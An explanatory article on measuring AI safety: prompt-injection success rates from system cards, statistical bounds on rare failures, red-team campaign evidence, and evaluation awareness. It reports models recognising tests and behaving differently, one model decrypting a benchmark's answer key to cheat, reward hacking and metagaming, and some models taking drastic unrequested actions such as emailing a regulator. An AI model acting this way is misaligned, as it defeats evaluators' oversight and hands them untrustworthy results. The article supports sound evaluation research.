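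In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), it concludes that Sol was ten times as likely to be successfully attacked. With one attempt, the rates are 0.2% and 3.1%, so Sol's is roughly 15 times as high. Opus 5 does better in both cases, but the "ten times" figure applies only to 15 attempts. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model took part in the competition that supplied the attacks.

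The same concern may apply to one of Anthropic's own comparisons. For the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker developed its attacks on "a previous set of models" (not named in the card's coding section) and then used them on the latest ones. The attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, both with extended thinking. If Opus 4.8 was among the earlier models, the attacks had been adapted to it but not to Opus 5. Opus 5 also did much better than Opus 4.8 in the computer and browser tests, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Counted by scenario, the coding attacks succeeded in 23 out of 40 for Opus 4.8 and 13 out of 40 for Opus 5, a much smaller relative difference than in the rates per attempt.

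The choice of goals also affects the ranking. In coding, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Claude Mythos 5 (0.45%) than against Opus 5 (0.56%). In the browser test without safeguards, they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. A company that needs an agent to browse the web would therefore rank the two models differently from one that needs it only to write code.

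Anthropic says it highlights the best scores in these tables without taking the margin of error into account. It describes Opus 5 as somewhat less robust than Claude Sonnet 5 in coding, where attackers broke 13 of the 40 scenarios with Opus 5 and 7 with Sonnet 5. If the scenarios were two independent random samples, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about ±19 points. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might show whether the difference is real, but this requires results for each scenario. Anthropic also gives no scorer error rates alongside the coding and computer-use results. In the browser test, a program checks whether each attack worked, so differences in how the scorer reads each model's answers are less likely to affect the comparison.

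Comparing the two cards is riskier still. Opus 4.6 had a 0% failure rate in the February coding test, and Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 scenarios in July. These figures don't show whether the newer model was weaker or the attacks were stronger. Anthropic avoided this problem when it introduced the stronger attacker for computer use in February, by publishing results for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 against the old attacker and the new one.

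## What does a test with no failures prove?

When a red team never succeeds, as in Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model may never fail, it may fail only rarely, or the test may have been too small or too easy to expose a failure.

A test with no failures doesn't establish a model's failure rate, according to Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied an open model, Qwen3-8B, and a version further trained to compare secret passwords safely. Both versions typically made no mistakes in 2,000 tries each, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand tries to show that it had.

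### From a clean result to an upper bound

If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing any one of them. Its chance of passing *n* independent prompts in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A clean result can't reveal *p*, but it makes high values of *p* implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore

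*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a medical paper from 1983.

AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That bound is useful, but many unacceptable models would get the same result. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

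| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut the chance of passing below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.995% | about 30 million |

Kaur compared these numbers with eight widely used test sets. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so finding no failures on any one of them is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Showing that a model has improved takes even more prompts. If the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one half as often, an evaluator would need to test each model on about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

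How many prompts are enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the regulator should require 915 prompts without a failure before approving the release. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the number rises to 92,097.

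Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. An evaluator would expect about five failures at 1% and about three at 0.5%, so finding only one is also evidence for 0.5%.

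### Which inputs does the bound cover?

The rule of three treats the prompts as random draws from some population, and the bound applies only to that population. Suppose a model passes 520 prompts in English but fails on every prompt in Welsh. If 1% of its users' prompts are in Welsh, its failure rate in use is at least 1%, above the bound of 0.57%, and if half are in Welsh, it is at least 50%. Kaur points out that, without an assumption connecting the test distribution to the deployment distribution, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use.

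For a **fixed test set**, the assumption might be that the model fails on the test prompts at least as often as on users' prompts, because the test prompts are harder. This is plausible for requests for forbidden content. It is less plausible for a failure like calculator hacking, which appeared when ChatGPT users asked ordinary questions and which harmful requests would probably never trigger. The assumption is even weaker if the test set has been published, because a developer may have trained the model to refuse those prompts.

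A **random sample of user conversations** needs a weaker assumption, namely that future users will resemble the ones in the sample. If a model responds to 100,000 random WildChat prompts without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000 for the kinds of prompts WildChat's volunteers wrote in 2023 and 2024. That bound doesn't cover the long tasks with tools that people give to models now.

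The scorer also matters. If it catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues allowed for imperfect detection when they bounded the rate of new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. If their audit of about 700,000 responses could reliably detect a single case, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4 in 100,000. Their actual bound of about 3 in 100,000 is nearly seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit needs ten cases to detect a behaviour and allowed for up to ten new behaviours, any of which might by chance be unusually rare in the sample.

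A red-teaming campaign that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. To calculate this bound, an evaluator has to know how many independent trials there were.

### When 520 prompts count as fewer

Test builders often write many prompts from one template, for example by changing only the name of the drug in a request for instructions. Like DROP's questions about a single passage, such prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

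*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a template are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same result).

If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and *ρ* were 0.1, the divisor would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

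Kaur says that using the effective sample size in the rule of three is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the groups when the correlation is large. In Kaur's reporting template, evaluators are asked to estimate *ρ* from the test run or give an upper limit for it. But a correlation can't be estimated from a run without failures, because the results don't vary, so evaluators have to use an estimate from a model that did fail or choose a cautious value.

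Asking the same question repeatedly creates the same problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported a test that sampled five responses from its model Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. On four of the prompts, the model gave at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. On one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful.

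Adaptive red teaming is an extreme case of dependence between attempts. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the model's response to the last, has completed one trial. If the expert starts from a mistaken idea about the model's weaknesses, all 100 attempts may fail for the same reason. Kaur counts a second trial only when another person, or an automated attacker with a new random seed, starts afresh without any information from the earlier campaign.

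Counting campaigns instead of attempts greatly raises the upper bound. With 100 failed attempts, the rule of three would give a bound of about 3%. With one failed campaign, the exact formula gives 95%, which is almost no information. The bound is 45% for five failed campaigns and 26% for ten.

Extra attempts are still useful, even though a campaign counts as one trial however many attempts it includes. A campaign of 100 attempts is more likely to find a weakness than a campaign of five, so finding none is stronger evidence of safety.

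### What a failed campaign is worth

The bounds above treat every campaign alike, but a failure by an excellent red team should reassure us more than a failure by a poor one. Kaur measures the difference by comparing two probabilities: *q*₁, the chance that the campaign would succeed against an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

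(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)

The evaluator in the table initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The first two pairs of rates are Kaur's, and the last is added for contrast.

| Success rate against an unsafe model | Success rate against a safe model | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the model is unsafe after one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1/9 | 10% |
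| 0.90 | 0.85 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 45% |

If a red-teaming campaign has a 0.9 chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 0.1 chance against a safe one, a failed campaign is strong evidence of safety, because it would happen 90% of the time with a safe model and only 10% of the time with an unsafe one. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.85, a campaign would fail only 15% of the time with a safe model and 10% with an unsafe one, so it would take more than five failed campaigns to provide as much evidence. The success rate against a safe model can be as high as 0.85 when the scorer counts harmless answers as successes.

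The last row describes a weak red team. Its success would be strong evidence that the model is unsafe, since success is 20 times as likely against an unsafe model as against a safe one, but the evaluator learns almost nothing if it fails. Anthropic's old automated attacker for computer use, which the company had to replace with a stronger one, was probably of this kind.

An evaluator therefore needs an estimate of *q*₁ to know how much a failed campaign proves. Kaur proposes using a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness or dangerous ability in question. The red team attacks it without being told which model it is, and the evaluator records how often the team succeeds. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

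One or two campaigns against the reference model are not enough to estimate *q*₁. Even if nine out of ten succeed, the best estimate is 0.9, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. If *q*₁ were 0.55 and *q*₀ were 0.1, a failed campaign would only halve the odds that the new model is unsafe, instead of dividing them by nine.

The reference model should also have a weakness about as hard to find as the one the evaluator is worried about. A developer can easily make a model that answers every harmful request, but any red team would succeed against it, including one that could never find a well-hidden flaw. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model that is known to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*₀, which can only make the evidence look weaker than it is.

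Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. That matters little for the mathematics, which Kaur acknowledges is elementary and readers can check with a calculator, but the assumptions deserve more scrutiny.

The calculation allows for only two kinds of model. A campaign that fails to break a model may be strong evidence that it doesn't break 90% of the time but weak evidence that it doesn't break 20% of the time, and a 20% rate might also be unacceptable. Multiplying the evidence from several campaigns also assumes they are independent, but people who start afresh may still share ideas. Several teams might all have missed the template that only one participant supplied in Gray Swan's competition.

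Kaur also claims that no feasible test can certify the absence of very rare failures through clean results. The calculation behind this claim assumes that an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 and a safe model fails half as often. But OpenAI examined about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4, which would lower that threshold to about 2 in a million. Any test has such a threshold, but how low it is depends on the evaluator's budget.

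### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are far too rare for tests of that size to find reliably. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it, yet a service with a billion conversations would produce about 100 cases.

One suggestion is that future replays could include a larger share of risky conversations than occurs in real use, and then correct for the imbalance. If one conversation in 10,000 involves deleting a company's data, and the model makes a disastrous mistake in one in 1,000 of those, the overall rate is one in ten million. An evaluator who replays 10,000 conversations about deleting data can expect about ten failures, and can then multiply the measured rate of 1/1,000 by 1/10,000 to estimate the overall rate. A random sample of all conversations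 would have to contain 100 million to yield as many failures.

The correction works only for the risky conversations that the evaluator thought of. Suppose the evaluator also replays a million other conversations and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate for those is 3 in a million, which is 30 times the rate just measured. The evaluator has a good estimate of one danger but can't say that the total failure rate is close to one in ten million.

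Evaluators can apply the same idea to a model's responses, since a model may occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt it nearly always refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful response. Scoring errors, which also add up over 10,000 tries, may explain some of these harmful results, but the same scorer flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

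To avoid generating 10,000 responses each time, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from this unsafe version and gave each harmful response a weight:

weight = (probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe version)

If 100 out of 1,000 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, the estimated rate for the original is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

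The estimates also varied greatly with wording. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for a paraphrase with the same meaning. The lower figure is uncertain, because checks with 10,000 responses can't confirm a rate that low. Still, an evaluator who had tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk from people who ask for the same thing differently.

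Importance sampling can give an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error in the sample. This happens when the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the original does, so the sample contains none of the failures that matter. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained the unsafe version to produce the rare event while penalising it for straying too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

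Yang and colleagues needed to know the true probabilities, so they used small models, GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2, and simple events, mainly a particular word or word fragment appearing in a short text. Even so, with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, they had to allow for an error of about 16× in either direction to cover 95% of the estimates for a typical event rarer than one in ten million. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but too imprecise to show whether an update has halved the risk.

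They also tested the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which borrows sampling methods from statistical physics. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift the sampling toward half-written responses that seem likely to end in a failure.

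Reichherzer and colleagues made the password model fail more often by comparing its word probabilities before and after the training and reversing the change until unsafe code became common. In one run, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. They then estimated how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate falls as the model returns to normal, and extended that trend in a straight line to estimate the unmodified model's failure rate. Across this and similar tasks, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, which were as low as about one in 100,000.

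They also applied importance sampling to the same responses. It worked well on simple tasks, where the model could fail in only one way. On one longer programming task, none of the real model's failures appeared among the amplified ones, and importance sampling gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low, while extending the line gave an estimate 1.3 times too high. On another task, extending the line gave an estimate about eight times too low. All of this evidence comes from one fairly small model writing short pieces of code.

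### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Another approach is to look at how risk varies between prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt in a small test would produce a particular harmful output, even if that output never appeared during the test. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger collection of prompts.

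Their method assumes that −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten, where *p* is the probability that the worst of *n* prompts produces the output. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing it (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a chance of about one in 60.

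Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, including those from smaller tests, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

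Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes little computation. A model can give the same instructions in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

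Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a better way to estimate the probability for each prompt. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first, so this did little to test forecasting at a much larger scale.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and never to the billions of prompts a popular service receives. Because each forecast depends on ten prompts, it can change considerably with a different sample. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, but an attacker will change a prompt that fails.

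Importance sampling and the method of Reichherzer and colleagues also require access to a model's weights or its full word probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. And an evaluator has to specify the failure in advance. Williams and colleagues warn that if a new model fails only when people use abilities the old one lacked, even a corrected sample of old conversations may never trigger the failure.

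## Do models recognise some kinds of input as tests?

Even a large test without failures is weak evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers usually study this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking a model whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or by searching its written reasoning for remarks that this may be a test. Neither method shows whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

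### When recognition biases a result

Suppose a model fails at a rate *f*ₜ on inputs that it takes for tests and *f*ᵤ on inputs that it takes for real use. It takes a share *r* of the inputs in an evaluation for tests, and a share *s* of the inputs in deployment. If the inputs are otherwise alike, the failure rate in the evaluation minus the failure rate in deployment is

(*r* − *s*)(*f*ₜ − *f*ᵤ)

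Recognising a test biases the result only if it changes what the model does. For example, a model might recognise every test input and mistake 5% of real inputs for tests. If it fails 1% of the time when it classifies an input as a test and 4% of the time otherwise, its failure rate is 1% in the evaluation but 3.85% in deployment. If it fails 4% of the time either way, both rates are 4%.

The bias can go in either direction. A model may act more cautiously during a safety test, which makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic gives this as a reason for making the scenarios more realistic in Petri 2.0, a later version of its auditing tool. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might also behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions in a simulation harm nobody. In a capability test, the score is too low if the model deliberately underperforms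 and too high if it uses its knowledge of the test to cheat.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported a case of cheating on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

Cheating had little effect on the score. In the change log of the model's system card, Anthropic says that an improved check found 11 unintended solutions among the results of a multi-agent version. After Anthropic blocked the leaks, the system still solved eight of those problems, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Some of the 11 solutions may not have involved recognising the test, since an agent can also find leaked answers by accident. But a model that identifies the benchmark can search for the answers, and in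 this case encrypting them didn't stop it.

### How well models recognise tests when asked

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of how well models tell evaluations from real use. As Li and colleagues describe it, nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from an evaluation or from real use. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

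Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Whether a model classifies a task as a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 classified more than 89% of tasks from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench as evaluations when Li and colleagues asked about the tasks' origin, but at most 5% when they asked about the motivation behind them. Both answers are understandable, because these benchmarks consist of realistic work that someone has turned into a test.

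Recognition scores also depend on which model wrote the replies in the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real coding conversations, and all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements. If the real conversations in a dataset come from one model and the test transcripts from another, a judge may be telling them apart by writing style.

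Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may make it more suspicious. If its suspicion of every transcript rises equally, the ranking of transcripts stays the same, which is why Li and colleagues prefer a measure based on ranking. The percentage of transcripts classified as tests can still rise, so it needs to be compared with the percentage for transcripts from real use.

### GPT-5.2 on tests, real traffic and replays

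Williams and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-5.2, using about 300,000 real ChatGPT responses, a similar number of replays in which GPT-5.2 answered openings from its own past conversations, and six groups of conventional tests.

One copy of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and classified it as an evaluation or ordinary traffic. Other copies searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or score its work.

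| Source of input | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
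| MonorepoBench (private) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 recognised private tests about as easily as public ones, so it can't have relied mainly on remembering the questions. Its reasoning cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Keeping a test secret can prevent contamination, but a model can still recognise it as a test.

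A model that can recognise a test when asked may never mention it unprompted. GPT-5.2 classified nearly every AIME transcript as a test, yet it rarely reasoned about scoring while solving the problems. The zero results for capability tests are less informative, because the search was specifically for mentions of alignment tests.

The 26.80% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scenarios, which is about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That scenario supplied well over half of the transcripts, and the model mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of them. Across the other 14 scenarios, the published rates imply that roughly 2% of transcripts mention an alignment test and 11% contain metagaming. The sabotage scenario's subject may itself have prompted the mentions.

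Williams and colleagues also had a monitor rate how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 in reward-hacking tests, 50.5 in scheming tests, 9.5 on SWE-bench and 0.08 in real traffic. The ratings suggest that thoughts about scoring influence the model's decisions in some tests. But they are one copy of the model's interpretation of another copy's reasoning, and they don't show whether the model would have behaved better or worse without those thoughts.

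Many of the conversations behind the 5.38% for real traffic came from users who were informally testing what the model could do or wanted help with school assignments, so the figure doesn't just reflect mistakes. A realistic evaluation should therefore aim for about the same recognition rate rather than zero.

OpenAI infers from the similar rates that models don't seem able to tell replays from real traffic. The evidence supports this for GPT-5.2 and the question Williams and colleagues asked, but another model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed. Comparing real and replayed chats side by side would also be a harder test than classifying each one separately.

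GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations here, whereas in a forecast the new model might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. Results from GPT-5.4 offer some reassurance. It mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses when it replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use. These rates cover only what the model wrote in its reasoning, not what it could have recognised if asked.

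### Can red teaming give itself away?

An adaptive red team can give a model additional clues that it is being tested. For example, it is unusual for a user to keep returning to the same forbidden subject, or for an office to have the password to every system in the next file the model opens.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate clues in the environment from clues in the task. They noticed that the standard version of Petri sometimes generated suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. To make the environment more realistic, they gave the tested model a detailed imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used transcripts of their own staff's work with Claude Code as examples of real use.

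On ordinary coding tasks, three Claude models could hardly tell imitation transcripts from real ones. The most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still judged scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research to be more test-like than real use, often citing the high stakes in their reasoning.

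Across the research scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no mentions by GPT-5, but they couldn't see its full reasoning.

Rollback makes these rates hard to interpret, because the auditor may use it when the tested model becomes suspicious, leaving no suspicion in the final version of the conversation. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between suspicion in the final version, suspicion in any version, and average suspicion across all versions.

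A model can recognise a task as unusual without the test being misleading. Souly and colleagues point out that a model that finds a task suspicious in a test should find it equally suspicious in deployment, provided that the same kinds of task occur there. In the formula above, *r* and *s* would then be equal. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to mistake harmful WildChat conversations for tests.

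This argument works well for a red team that imitates an outside attacker, because real attackers also make odd and persistent requests. It is weaker for tests of sabotage inside an AI company. Models probably don't do much of the high-stakes work in those scenarios yet, and a model that did such work every day might have good reason to believe a test scenario was real.

Giving an auditor more chances can make its scenarios less convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, researchers let the auditor go back repeatedly and raised its limit from 30 turns to 235. The worst conversation from each audit showed more concerning behaviour than a standard audit did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion in these conversations. The conversations were three to five times as long as standard ones, which may explain the extra suspicion.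 All this evidence comes from automated auditors, and human red teamers may leave different clues.

### Does a more realistic test change behaviour?

Kissane and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge model an audit transcript alongside a real conversation and asking which was the test. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real conversation, so 50% would mean the judge can't tell them apart.

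In five scenarios, the auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program, made one of the tests impossible to pass and told the model not to change the tests. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often the model cheated. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often when the auditor had these materials, but the margin of error was large.

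Recognition may still have had an effect. Each condition had only 50 audits, so even a rise in cheating from 20% to 35% would not have been statistically significant. The judge still identified the more realistic audits about two thirds of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 may have recognised both versions.

*Improving Evaluation Realism* reports a larger experiment, with 149 scenarios and four tested models. Before each of the auditor's actions, a copy of the tested model criticised several drafts of that action and chose the one that seemed most like real use.

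| Tested model | Realism win rate, standard audit | Realism win rate, revised audit | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

The revisions also changed what the auditor asked for, so the results don't by themselves show that three models had been hiding bad behaviour from the standard audits. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt requests for harm, but went along with harm when the revised audits placed it inside routine work. In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The revised audits no longer created the situations that led to those actions.

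The audits also drifted away from their intended scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5. Its criticism took the audit's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour fell even in audits that stayed on their scenario, so drift doesn't fully explain the drop. Still, the experiment can't separate the effect of believing a situation is real from the effect of facing a different situation.

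Researchers can separate the two by keeping the input the same and changing the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test changed safety-relevant behaviour. These studies are the most direct evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, although the interventions may also change other things in the model. They don't show how large the bias is in any particular benchmark.

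### What the remedies leave unresolved

**Starting from real conversations** means evaluators don't have to invent a believable beginning. In OpenAI's replays, the tested model then writes only one response. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead let an auditor continue the conversation for up to three exchanges. They cut 100 public coding sessions partway through and steered each towards a situation where the model might exceed its instructions, such as finding a colleague's login details after its own had failed.

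Audits that continued real sessions had a realism win rate of 42%, close to the 43% for the original sessions. The rate was 29% for audits that the auditor built from scratch. In 900 continued audits, models never stated that they were in a test, and they expressed uncertainty in five. One of the 100 original sessions was also flagged.

The win rates rest on only ten sessions. Lim and Neo compared how realistic the continued and invented audits were, but not how the models behaved in them. All the openings came from Claude Code, but no Claude model was tested. The search for suspicion didn't cover whether the models noticed that another model had written the earlier replies. The auditor also steered so gently that some models never came across the colleague's login details, so their clean results don't show that they would have avoided misusing them.

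Realistic environments remove clues such as fake-looking tools, but they can't make an implausible scenario believable. Kissane and colleagues tried real prompts and code in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, and the realism win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and code raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a similar problem in chats. Individual messages became more convincing, but the conversation's overall shape and harmful subject still revealed the audit.

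**Measuring recognition alongside the result** at least lets readers see when a score may be misleading, and Li and colleagues want this to become standard practice. Searching the model's reasoning gives a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing that down. Asking the model directly probably gives something closer to an upper bound if it answers honestly, but Li and colleagues say nobody has tested whether it does.

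Correcting the score with either measurement also requires the model's failure rates when it does and doesn't believe it is being tested. An evaluator can't get these rates just by comparing transcripts with and without expressions of suspicion, because the scenarios that prompt suspicion may also be the ones most likely to cause failures. The evaluator would have to change the model's belief while keeping the task the same, and the most direct way to do that requires access to the model's internal activity.
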